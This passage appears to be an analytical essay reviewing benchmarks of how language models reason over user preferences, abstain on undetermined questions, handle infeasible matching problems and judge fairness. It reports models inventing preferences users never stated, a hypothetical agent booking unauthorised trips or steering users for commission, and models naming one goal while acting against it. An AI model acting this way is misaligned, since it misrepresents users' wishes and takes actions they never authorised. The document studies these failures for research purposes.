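An answer to an undetermined question counts as correct only if it indicates that the preferences do not settle the matter. A model that states an assumption and then commits to an answer gets no credit. Programs score the matchings and allocations, and their results agreed with an exhaustive search in all 1,800 small test cases. Every task has an efficient algorithm, so no model fails because the problem is computationally intractable. Most scores rest on 30 questions per model and condition, so an observed 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

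### Comparing packages

Suppose the holiday-maker has ranked ten cities without ties or gaps, and a travel company sells two-city tours, one to her first and tenth choices and another to her second and third. Her complete ranking of single cities gives only a partial preference over tours, and it doesn't settle which of these two she prefers. If her favourite city is worth 10 points to her and each place further down is worth one point less, the tours are worth 11 and 17 points. If her favourite is worth 30 and the other values stay the same, the tours are worth 31 and 17.

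Her ranking of the cities still determines some comparisons between tours. Her first and third choices together beat her second and tenth, because she prefers the first to the second and the third to the tenth. In general, one bundle dominates another if each item in the second can be paired with its own item in the first that the person likes at least as much. This rule assumes that the cities don't affect each other's value.

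The next table shows how the models compared bundles when they had a complete ranking of 50 items.

| Model | Correct when one bundle dominates | Abstains when neither dominates | Lets the best item decide when neither dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 17% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When neither bundle dominated, the models nearly always used a lexicographic rule, which picks the bundle with the better top item and uses the next-best items only to break a tie. They used this rule even when it was implausible. A person may well rank one book above 20 others and still prefer to receive the 20, but all four models chose a single highly ranked item over a bundle of lower-ranked ones every time, even when the bundle had more than 20 items.

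Each model applied the rule without saying so in 70% to 100% of its answers, and named it as an assumption in at most 17%. Even if naming the assumption earned credit, no model would score above 23%. When Hosseini and colleagues rewrote the rankings as stories about a person choosing a meal, GPT-5.2 never abstained in 60 attempts and GPT-OSS-120B did so once, so the format of the rankings does not explain the low scores.

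In the tests with truncated lists and with ties, the models had explicit permission to reply "Can't decide", but each did so in at most 20% of cases. This makes it harder to blame their answers on the question "Which bundle does she prefer?", which suggests that there is an answer. However, the permission was imperfectly worded because it applied "if there is no preference". A model could take this to mean a tie, or could reason that the person surely prefers one bundle even if nobody has said which.

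### Truncated lists and ties

The models did better when an option was visibly missing. With the words "if known" in the prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised every lookup question that had no answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. On one type of lookup, it recognised half of the unanswerable questions with 50 options and none with 200. It sometimes assumed that the question contained a typing error, or completed the list by adding the missing options in alphabetical order.

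Partial rankings were much harder. The prompt gave the models four options, two of which were missing from the person's list, and asked them to rank only the two that were on it. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% at every list length, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never exceeded 20%. Most answers ranked all four options. There is no basis for ordering the two missing options against each other, even if one assumes that people list their favourites first and so places both last.

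On the same view, some of the counting errors are less clearly errors. With 50 people, GPT-5.2 counted correctly in all cases when the lists were complete and in 40% when they were truncated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90% to 10%. In 83% and 89% of their wrong answers, respectively, the models counted anyone who listed the first option but not the second as preferring the first. Hosseini and colleagues call this unwarranted, but their own matching tasks treat unlisted partners as unacceptable, which ranks every listed partner above them. A developer who wants the stricter reading should state it in the prompt.

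Ties can also leave a question open, even when no preference is missing. Suppose a user ranks Rome first and ties Vienna and Lisbon for second. Whether Lisbon is in her top two depends on how the tie is broken. When asked to answer questions like this with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", GPT-5.2 chose "uncertain" 63% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 40%, GPT-OSS-120B 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro never.

### Opposite errors on partial orders

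Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the models could tell when a chain of stated preferences connects two options. They gave the models between 50 and 150 comparisons among 100 options and asked which of two options the person preferred. The table shows the results with 150 comparisons, where the questions that the preferences settled required a chain of length nine. The multiple-choice version included the answer "not enough information".

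| Model | Chain exists, open question | No chain, open question | Chain exists, multiple choice | No chain, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 10% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every chain but also gave a definite answer whenever no chain existed. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B made the opposite error, stopping the search too early and reporting that comparable options could not be compared. With the same number of comparisons, GPT-5.2 found all chains of length three but 80% of those of length five, so the difficulty was in following long chains.

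A model that always replied "not enough information" would score 0% on the determined questions and 100% on the undetermined ones, an average of 50%. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% in the open-ended version and 55% in the multiple-choice version. Its near-perfect score on undetermined questions is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise them. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably separated the two types of question, and only in the multiple-choice version.

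When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported answer, it usually justified it by counting how many other options each option beat or lost to. In the holiday example, Vienna beats Lisbon and Barcelona beats nothing, so this method would select Vienna. If the user then mentioned that she prefers Barcelona to both Milan and Porto, the count would favour Barcelona, although she still would not have compared it with Vienna.

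### Stability and the core with ties

A group's task can lack a solution even when nobody's preferences contain gaps. Without ties, a matching market always has a stable matching. Once people can be indifferent, there are three versions of stability:

- A matching is weakly stable if no two parties both strictly prefer each other to their partners.
- It is strongly stable if there is also no pair in which one party strictly prefers the other, who likes the first at least as much as their own partner.
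- It is super stable if no two unmatched parties like each other at least as much as they like their partners.

Suppose two workers, 1 and 2, and two employers, X and Y, are each indifferent between their two possible partners. The only complete matchings are 1–X with 2–Y and 1–Y with 2–X. Both are weakly and strongly stable because nobody strictly prefers anyone else to their partner. Neither is super stable, because in each there is a worker and an employer who aren't matched to each other but like each other exactly as much as their partners. In the first matching these are worker 1 and employer Y, and in the second they are worker 1 and employer X.

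Even strong stability can be impossible. If both workers prefer X to Y and X is indifferent between the two workers, whichever worker is matched with Y strictly prefers X, and X likes that worker as much as the one it is matched with.

The stronger versions are useful when a recorded tie might hide a preference. A matching is weakly stable if at least one way of breaking the ties makes it stable, such as breaking them all in favour of the current partners. It is super stable if it is stable under every way of breaking them. Weak and super stability are analogous to possible and necessary winners in an election.

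Exchange markets have a similar distinction. An allocation is in the weak core if no group could trade its original items so that every member does strictly better. It is in the strict core if no group could trade so that every member does at least as well and someone does better. The weak core always contains an allocation, but the strict core may be empty.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara hold cottage bookings for June, July and August respectively. Ann and Cara both want July most, while Ben likes June and August equally and better than July. If Ann does not get July, she and Ben can swap their original bookings, which gives her July and Ben one of his favourite months. A strict-core allocation must therefore give July to Ann. By the same reasoning, it must also give July to Cara. There is only one July booking, so no strict-core allocation exists.

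### Finding a solution or showing that there is none

For the strict core, strong stability and super stability, Hosseini and colleagues generated 30 markets with a solution and 30 without, at each of two sizes. One version of the prompt told the models to return an empty answer if no solution existed. With this instruction, the models gave the right answer about super stability at these rates:

| Model | 10 a side, solution exists | 10 a side, no solution | 30 a side, solution exists | 30 a side, no solution |
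|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 65% | 0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 73% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3% | 87% | 0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 53% |

The high scores in the last column do not show that the models detected infeasibility. In the larger markets that had a solution, GPT-OSS-120B never returned a usable matching, and GPT-5.2 failed to return one in 93% of cases. Both responded in almost the same way whether or not a solution existed. This over-abstention looks like good judgement on a benchmark that contains only infeasible instances.

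In the smaller markets, GPT-5.2 found a strict-core allocation whenever one existed and recognised 80% of the markets that had none. Its proofs, like the argument about Ann and Cara, derived forced assignments until two people needed the same item. For the larger markets, Hosseini and colleagues note that whenever GPT-5.2 claimed that an infeasible matching problem had no solution, it was right. But any such claim about an infeasible problem is right, so without the results for feasible markets, this is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 can recognise infeasibility.

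GPT-5.2 had the reverse problem with the strict core in larger markets. It found a correct allocation in only 10% of the markets that had one and recognised none of the infeasible ones. In small markets, it had broken ties in ways that let long trading cycles close, but in larger ones it often just took the first tied option, which never produced a strict-core allocation.

Without the instruction about empty answers, GPT-5.2 never explicitly claimed impossibility in any of 180 infeasible markets, although it had given valid impossibility arguments for many of the same markets when the prompt included it. The headline scores for this version are as high as 83% because they credit any reply without a usable outcome, except timeouts, even if it does not claim that no solution exists. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on small markets without a strongly stable matching fell from 70% to 0% when the instruction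 was removed.

The instruction can also make models miss solutions that exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro found a strongly stable matching in 90% of the small markets that had one without the instruction, but in only 70% with it. In the larger markets, GPT-5.2's rate was 40% without the instruction and 23% with it, a difference of five markets. In small markets, however, GPT-5.2 did somewhat better with the instruction even when a solution existed, so permission to abstain doesn't always make a model give up too soon.

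### Choosing from ready-made answers

Checking a matching should be easier than constructing one, so Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models four or five outcomes and asked them to pick the one that satisfied a named solution concept. Some versions included "None of the above" as an option.

The models no longer chose "None of the above" when a correct outcome was on the list. When no correct outcome was listed, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, GPT-OSS-120B 56% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3%. The models also picked wrong outcomes when the right one was available, and nearly all of these wrong outcomes satisfied a weaker version of the concept, such as weak stability instead of strong stability.

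A model's tendency to abstain thus depends on the task as well as on the model. A model that fails to construct a matching has nothing to submit, so returning an empty answer is easy. Committing to an answer is easier when a list contains a plausible near miss. An abstention rate measured on one type of task may therefore not carry over to the other.

### Better wording and worked examples

Adding "if known" or a multiple-choice option made the models recognise more undetermined preference questions overall, but the effect varied greatly between tasks. For bundle comparisons, Hosseini and colleagues also tried a general caution, which said that preferences may not determine the answer and told the model not to assume one, and a specific caution that named the type of comparison. A further prompt contained worked examples in which the correct response was that the preferences did not determine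 the answer.

| Prompt | GPT-5.2, one bundle dominates | GPT-5.2, neither dominates | GPT-OSS-120B, one bundle dominates | GPT-OSS-120B, neither dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Multiple choice | 97% | 0% | 83% | 37% |
| General caution | 43% | 80% | 73% | 63% |
| Specific caution | 73% | 27% | 27% | 93% |
| Worked examples | 93% | 10% | 97% | 83% |

The general caution made GPT-5.2 abstain in most of the undetermined cases, but also in many where one bundle was clearly better. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that prompting replaces one kind of error with another. This fits GPT-5.2 but is too strong for GPT-OSS-120B. Worked examples raised that model's score on undetermined comparisons from 0% to 83% and lowered its score on determined ones by only three points.

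A better argument against relying on examples is that the improvement did not transfer between kinds of question. On questions about an item that a person had never ranked, examples of the same kind raised three models from 0%: Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 97%, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 90% and GPT-OSS-120B to 83%. With examples about bundles, all three stayed at 0%. GPT-5.2 improved only slightly with either set. Examples can work when every question has the same structure, as in a fixed survey form, but a travel assistant receives many kinds of question, and its developer can't know in advance which ones the user's preferences will leave undetermined.

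### Feedback and code

Feedback helped when the model had submitted an allocation or matching to correct. GPT-OSS-120B on small markets and GPT-5.2 on larger ones got up to three attempts each. After a wrong allocation or matching, a program listed some of the groups or pairs who could block it. This produced large gains for the strict core but almost none for super stability, where both models mostly returned an empty answer. If a solution existed, the feedback on an empty answer revealed that fact but included no blocking pairs. Most real users could not provide even this hint without solving the problem first.

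Letting the models write and run programs had a larger effect. The next table compares GPT-5.2's results with and without code. The results with code come from only ten markets per cell, and only they include markets with 50 participants on each side.

| Task | Size | Without code: solution exists / no solution | With code: solution exists / no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict core | 10 | 100% / 80% | 100% / 100% |
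| Strict core | 30 | 10% / 0% | 90% / 70% |
| Strict core | 50 | Not tested | 100% / 30% |
| Super stability | 10 | 87% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
| Super stability | 30 | 0% / 97% | 90% / 90% |
| Super stability | 50 | Not tested | 0% / 10% |

Code helps because the definition of a solution can be used directly as a test. A program can generate an outcome, look for a group or pair that would block it, and try another if it finds one. With ten people a side, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to pair everyone up, so the program can test them all and report if none works. With 30 a side, there are about 2.7 × 10³², and GPT-5.2 switched to partial searches.

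A partial search can find a solution but usually cannot show that there is none. For the strict core, GPT-5.2's program ran top trading cycles with random tie-breaking until the result passed the test. This succeeded in all ten feasible markets with 50 people, but in infeasible ones it kept searching until time ran out. For super stability at the same size, GPT-5.2 tried to implement Robert Irving's efficient 1994 algorithm, which either finds a solution or shows that none exists. The model left out a step, and its programs wrongly reported that feasible markets had no solution.

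Other models benefited less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs usually did not check the final outcome, and the model found a strict-core allocation in only 10% of feasible markets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% on infeasible strict-core problems with 30 people but 0% on feasible ones.

For preference questions, code removed the mistakes caused by long lists but did not help when the preferences left the answer undetermined. With code, the models answered every undetermined bundle comparison and ranking incorrectly. They had adopted a lexicographic rule for comparing bundles before writing the program, so the program applied that rule and returned a definite answer for every pair.

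A request for a super stable matching comes with a definition that a program can check an outcome against, but when asked which bundle someone prefers, the model has to notice for itself that the ranking may not determine the answer. For two bundles of equal size, a program can check this by sorting both from best to worst and comparing them position by position. If each bundle is ahead somewhere, neither dominates, and the program should report that the ranking doesn't settle which one the person prefers. A developer who knows which comparisons an assistant will make can supply this check in advance instead of relying on the model to think of it.

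### Abstention on other questions

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four models and drew the preferences at random. They don't expect more realistic rankings to change the pattern, but they haven't checked. Their results don't show whether a model fails to notice that a question is undetermined, or notices and answers anyway. Research on abstention in other fields is relevant to this question and covers some newer models.

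*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events too recent for the model to know. Others leave out a necessary fact or leave unclear what the user wants. One example gives the dose per kilogram of a dog's medicine and asks how much to give, but omits the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

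Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones. To test the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason step by step with the versions they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting one of the models reason more increased its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention the same or made it worse. The models often invented the missing fact. They also expressed doubt more often in their reasoning than in their final answers.

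This comparison covers only two pairs of models, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training which rewards correct final answers makes models more likely to give definite answers. This is plausible because a training set without unanswerable questions never rewards abstention. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped and caused little needless abstention, which was a better result than the cautions about bundles produced.

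Undetermined preferences are harder to spot than many of the gaps in AbstentionBench. Trying to calculate the dog's dose reveals that a number is missing, but in a bundle comparison the model has every item's position and can easily produce an answer even when the preferences don't determine one. Infeasible instances have no counterpart in AbstentionBench.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often answer the unsolvable ones anyway. If they also detect when preferences don't settle a question, developers could read that signal from the model's internal activity and use it to make the model ask the user. But *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out that a missing quantity, a passage that lacks the answer and a question nobody can answer may not share one signal. Different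 types of preference question may not share one either, since worked examples fail to transfer between them.

More recent models still differ widely in how often they abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic, always with an option to abstain. One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The replacement raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. When the correct answer was present, OpenAI's Astra abstained 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did. Astra's rate rose to about 74% when the correct answer was absent.

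Abstaining on these questions is not always a fault, even though Wilcox and colleagues score it as one when the correct answer is present. The models did not see the papers, and a model that doesn't know an obscure measurement has good reason not to guess. Preference questions are a cleaner test because the prompt contains everything needed to work out whether an answer follows. Still, the Arctic results confirm that a high abstention rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the model responds when a correct answer is available.

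Training on infeasible problems may help more than wording. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained for such problems, including colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match. On networks unlike those in its training data, the model succeeded on 94.4% of the solvable problems and recognised 81.6% of the unsolvable ones. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 on super stability without code were 0% and 97%, a much worse balance, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

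An easier approach is to ask about feasibility separately. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, asked 12 models for engineering designs, some of which were physically impossible. Three models accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond the point of collapse, even though they calculated the limit precisely when asked for it separately. In many of these replies, the model stated that the load exceeded the limit and accepted the design anyway. When asked only whether a design was feasible, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all the impossible new designs they were shown and none of the possible ones.

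An assistant could similarly check whether her statements settle the choice before choosing which trip to book. This may help less with preferences than with beams. A model can compare a load with a limit in one step, but to recognise that her statements don't rank two cities, it must rule out every chain of comparisons that could connect them, and GPT-5.2 often failed to find chains that existed.

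## What a preference-reasoning score says about alignment

Hosseini and colleagues call reasoning over preferences fundamental to alignment. They warn that an agent built on the models they tested may take actions its user never authorised and present them as her wishes. Low scores support that warning, but it is less clear what a high score would support. Several steps lie between a model's score and an assistant that does what its user wants:

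| What the assistant has to do | In the holiday example | What the benchmarks test |
|---|---|---|
| Read the preferences | Find that she prefers Vienna to Lisbon | Lookup questions |
| Compute what follows | Conclude that she prefers Rome to Lisbon | Comparisons, counts and matchings |
| Recognise when nothing follows | Leave Vienna and Barcelona unranked | Undetermined questions and infeasible instances |
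| Act on the result | Ask her, or use a default she has agreed to | Very little, because the model only writes an answer |

Reading is the easiest step, at least for short lists. With 100 options, all four models answered at least 97% of lookup questions correctly when the answer was in the list. With 200 options, they answered between 50% and 73% correctly.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea from psychological testing to language models. One requirement is content validity, which means that the tasks cover every important aspect of the phenomenon. The benchmark meets this requirement well as a test of preference reasoning, but not as a test of alignment, because it leaves out how the assistant learns the preferences and what it does with them.

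### Whether the model itself needs the skill

A developer could object that a model doesn't need to solve matching problems, because a short program can solve them without errors. Kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors, already work this way. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) gives this as a case where a moral decision is hard to separate from a computation that seems to exceed human abilities. People can decide which patients should have priority and let an algorithm find the matches. Nobody would doubt doctors' values just because they can't do the calculation by hand.

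The objection holds for computing matchings. A model that fails to match 50 workers with 50 employers on its own can still serve its users well by calling a correct solver, so a low score on this task is weak evidence of misalignment.

A solver does not help a model recognise gaps in a user's stated preferences, because it works on whatever problem the model enters. If the model enters a preference for Vienna over Barcelona that the user never stated, the solver will return a correct answer to the wrong problem. This happened when the models used code to compare bundles, since their programs contained the same unsupported rule as their written answers. A developer can add a check for gaps, but the model itself will still lack the ability to recognise them.

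How much competence an assistant needs also depends on how freely it acts. A user who confirms every booking can notice when the assistant has attributed the wrong preference to her, but if it books while she sleeps, there has to be another way to catch the mistake.

### Why the skill is not enough

The dealer in the money pump also needs to reason well about preferences. To sell the user a worse Lisbon trip than the one she started with, he has to notice that she has no preference between Barcelona and either Lisbon trip. A booking agent that earns commission could use the same knowledge to steer her towards the more profitable city. A high score therefore shows that a model can work out what a person wants, but not that it will use that knowledge to help them.

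A well-meaning agent may also fail to act on its own conclusions. In one part of the benchmark, models saw several matchings or allocations, each satisfying a different solution concept, and selected the one they preferred most. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each response and identified the concept the responding model was aiming for. Hosseini and colleagues compared this aim with the concept the selected outcome satisfied. The models often named one aim and picked an outcome that violated it, especially when the preferences contained ties or missing options.

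The judge's readings seem fairly reliable. One of the researchers independently labelled 36 responses and agreed with the judge at 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two other judge models agreed with the researcher less, at 0.72 and 0.76. They differed mainly on allocations with incomplete lists, so the results there are less certain.

Hosseini and colleagues call this pattern "intention-action misalignment", a term that suggests more than the evidence supports. Someone who misreads a price may book the wrong flight while still wanting the cheapest one. The models often fail to check whether a matching is stable, so many of the mismatches could be mistakes of this kind. The explanations are also imperfect evidence of intentions, because the prompts asked GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B to explain their approach after giving the answer, so the explanations may be rationalisations.

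A follow-up question could separate the two possibilities. After a model picks an outcome, researchers could ask it in a new conversation whether that outcome satisfies the concept it named. If it correctly answers no, an inability to check is less likely to explain its choice.

The models' goals also changed with the task. When no goal was stated, they usually tried the standard algorithm to produce an allocation, but mostly picked the one with the best average rank when choosing from a list. A user who doesn't name a goal may therefore get a plan that serves a different one depending on whether the assistant draws it up or picks it from a list.

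### What the test conditions leave open

The rule that an openly stated assumption earns no credit seems harsh, because a user who reads "I assumed that your favourite city matters most" can object. Hosseini and colleagues therefore scored the undetermined bundle comparisons again and gave credit for stated assumptions:

| Model | Credit only for abstaining | Credit also for a stated assumption |
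|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% |

The strict rule clearly does not cause the low scores on bundles. It may matter more for truncated lists, where assumptions are often easier to defend. Timing also matters for an agent, because a stated assumption is useful if the user sees it before the agent pays for a trip, but much less useful if she finds it later in a log.

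A more serious problem is that any score of this kind depends on the prompt's wording as well as the model. On the questions about ties at the edge of a person's top choices, GPT-5.2 usually answered "uncertain" if the prompt offered that answer. When it had to list the top choices first and then answer only yes or no, it said yes 90% of the time. Neither yes nor no is correct for these questions, so the second result partly reflects how the question was asked.

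The mix of questions can change which prompt scores better. Suppose a person has ranked a set of items without ties, and we draw two random bundles of n different items each. The probability that neither bundle dominates is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is one third for bundles of two and one half for bundles of three. GPT-5.2 got 100% of determined comparisons and 0% of undetermined ones right without a hint, and 43% and 80% with the general caution. If those accuracies held for both bundle sizes, it would score 67% on pairs without the caution and 55% with it, but 50% and 61.5% on triples. These scores count an unnecessary question and an unauthorised purchase as equally bad, which few users would accept.

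Hosseini and colleagues also kept only markets in which different goals required different outcomes. This made it clear which goal a model had met but excluded easy cases where one outcome is best by several standards. Their view that random rankings did not affect the pattern is doubtful for matchings, since a shared ranking made markets easier in the 2025 tests. It is more plausible for bundles, since whether one bundle dominates another depends only on the items' positions in the ranking.

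Finally, the four models are no longer the newest. Later models will probably compute better, as they did in EconEvals, but they may not be better at recognising gaps. OpenAI's newer model Astra often abstained on the questions about Arctic research, but it also abstained when the correct answer was available.

### Judgements about fairness

Some studies test values more directly by asking models to divide goods or judge a division. Two examples are *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) and a 2026 study by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah. According to Hosseini and colleagues, both found that models tend to maximise the total benefit, while people care more about spreading it equally. For example, such a model would favour giving two people 10 and 2 over giving each of them 5. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts.

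Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, put the models in the position of someone who receives a share. They used the answers of 150 people from an earlier study, who had each judged ten divisions of a treasure among four pirates. Each model answered each person's questions once, in the same order.

In one example, the participant values the whole treasure at $236 and her share at $73. This division is proportional for her because she gets at least a quarter of the total value, or $59. It is envy-free for her only if she values no other pirate's share at more than $73. Weaker standards allow small departures from proportionality and envy-freeness, such as envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the other pirate's share.

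Models and people ranked these standards in the same order, but most models were stricter. People accepted shares that met only a weaker standard about half the time, and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. Three of the models also took part in the 2025 tests of stable matching, so we can compare the two results:

| Model | Stable matchings produced | Fairness answers that matched the person's |
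|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-70B | 26% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 60% |

The model that was worst at matching, the small Phi-4-14B, had the highest agreement with people of all seven models in the main comparison, at 67%. The newest, GPT-5.6-Terra, reached 61%. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, but nothing here suggests that skill with rankings brings a model closer to people's views of fairness. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) warns against presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety, and a developer who cites a rising matching score as evidence of alignment would be open to that criticism.

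The agreement rates also need careful interpretation, because people disagree with each other. If three out of four people accept a share, a model that always accepts it can match only 75% of them. Han and colleagues found the most agreement between models and people on very small and very large shares, where people also agreed most with one another.

The models applied different standards depending on the question. They tended to check whether their share was proportional or envy-free when asked if it was acceptable. When the question was whether they wanted to swap with another pirate, they reasoned mainly about their own gain in 65% to 97% of cases, unless the division was envy-free. The two questions pose different decisions, so this is more than sensitivity to phrasing. A developer who chooses one of the questions also chooses a standard of fairness, perhaps unintentionally.

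When participants could see how much the other pirates valued each share, the models accepted a mutually beneficial swap in over 80% of the cases where one was available, while people did so in fewer than half. Many people made at least one swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, but most models never did. Whether never making such swaps is a fault depends on whom the model represents. An agent negotiating for a user should take her generosity into account if she is generous, but it shouldn't give away her property if she has never expressed a wish to be.

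Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, question whether AI should imitate observed human behaviour, because samples may be unrepresentative, some people refuse to answer, and others favour whichever option comes first. They would rather start from explicit axioms, since they think people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. Their argument is persuasive for preference reasoning, where nobody wants a model to copy people's logical mistakes. It is less persuasive for fairness, because an envy-free division of indivisible goods often doesn't exist, and people then have to decide which weaker standard they can accept. Data about people can help with that decision, although the sample in *Fair Like Us?* came mostly from the United States and Canada.

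According to Hosseini and colleagues, *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and others, 2024) found that a model's choice among candidates depended on the order in which they were listed and on the voting rule. If reversing the list changes a model's vote, the vote is poor evidence of any underlying preference.

### Hesitation over hard choices

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people choose between two patients who need the same kidney and differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Each model answered a set of 14 such questions 60 times. People gave the less popular answer 17.3% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

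A critic could reply that one model isn't a population, so its answers need not vary as much as those of many people. Dickerson and colleagues respond that the spread of its answers matters because a single deployed model may advise on many cases. This is a good response for a system that advises hospitals, but a personal assistant should usually reflect one person's views consistently.

The study's other result avoids this problem. When the prompt included the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and the models rarely did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that chose it most often, did so much less often than people. The models still didn't hesitate often when the coin was replaced with "I need more information" or "Both patients are too similar." Differences between people can't explain this gap, because a single person can hesitate.

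The kidney questions also differ from undetermined preference questions because they contain nobody's preferences. A model that picks the younger patient makes its own value judgement rather than drawing a false conclusion about anyone's preferences, and a test of preference reasoning does not measure value judgements.

In another experiment, 289 people and several models compared eight patient profiles in every possible pair. People gave priority to youth, but they sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious illness. The two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' drinking habits and health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always favoured the lighter drinker. These four models' rule resembles the lexicographic rule for bundles, in which the best item decides. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two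 studies asked different kinds of question and tested mostly different models.

Training changed how often models hesitated more than it helped them hesitate on the same questions as people. Dickerson and colleagues used 40 decisions from each of 132 people, training four open models on the first 30 and testing them on the last ten. With the coin flip available, the accuracy of Qwen-3-14B rose from 45% to 66%. But more than 60% of the trained models' hesitations came on questions that the person had decided, and the models missed over 75% of the person's hesitations. A developer who checked only the overall rate of hesitation would not notice these errors.

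### When the assistant has to find out the preferences

Hosseini and colleagues included the preferences in the prompt in all their preference-reasoning tests. A real user may not have said anything relevant, and the assistant then has to decide what to ask. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2026) turns existing benchmarks into conversations with simulated users who differ in their expertise and in how they like an answer explained. A model has to discover these preferences by asking questions and adapt its answer to them. The score uses a detailed rubric to measure how well the answer fits the user's preferences.

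Across 21 models and ten tasks, 29.0% of simple attempts to personalise an answer fitted the user's preferences worse than a generic answer did. Generic answers did not serve individual users well either. A model that reasons well from stated preferences could still give a poorly fitting answer if it asks the wrong questions or guesses what the user prefers.

Asking users more questions does not always help. In the earlier version of the paper, *PrefDisco* (2025), conversations of a fixed length made answers fit users' preferences worse on mathematics and science tasks but better on social reasoning. The simulated users also make the task easier in one respect, because the researchers wrote their preferences in advance and a good question therefore has an answer. A real user asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona may not have a preference.

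### Measuring agreement with one user

To test whether an assistant acts on a particular person's preferences, researchers need a way to compare its choices with her ranking. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, propose two measures. Strict preference overlap is the share of the user's strict preferences that the assistant also holds. The Kendall distance with penalty counts the pairs that the assistant ranks the opposite way, plus a fraction p of the pairs that only one of the two treats as tied:

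distance = reversed pairs + p × pairs that only one side ties.

In their example, a user ranks five objects that could help in the rain. She ties a raincoat with an umbrella, ranks both above a jacket, and ranks the jacket above a laptop and keys, which she also ties. She has eight strict preferences and two ties. One assistant correctly ties the raincoat and umbrella at the top but also ties the other three objects with each other. Another ranks all five objects without ties, in an order that respects every strict preference. The first assistant has an overlap of six out of eight, or 75%, and the second has 100%. If p is one half, both have a distance of 1, because the first ties two pairs that the user ranks and the second ranks two pairs that she ties.

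The measures can favour different systems. Karnysheva and colleagues tested several ways of extracting a ranking of 40 objects from older models such as GPT-4. With GPT-4, a method that scored objects by pairwise comparisons preserved 85% of the user's strict preferences, while one that merged objects into about two large tiers preserved only 14%. But with slightly different prompts, the second method had the better (lower) distance, 170.7 against 241.5. A developer therefore has to decide whether inventing a preference is worse than missing one.

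Both measures assume that the user has a complete ranking. The holiday-maker's statements settle only four of the six pairs of cities. An assistant that adopts any of the three completions without ties has 100% overlap on those four pairs, even though it has invented preferences for the other two. A fair test would separately count the preferences that the assistant adds without support. Karnysheva and colleagues warn developers not to treat agreement with preferences as evidence of alignment in general.

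### A test that ends with the user's verdict

A more informative test would give an assistant a real task for a real person, with gaps in her preferences, a cost for asking questions and a later review. With travel bookings, it could work as follows:

1. Each participant privately compares a set of trips, with "neither" as a permitted answer. Researchers repeat some comparisons on another day and use small price changes to separate ties from gaps.
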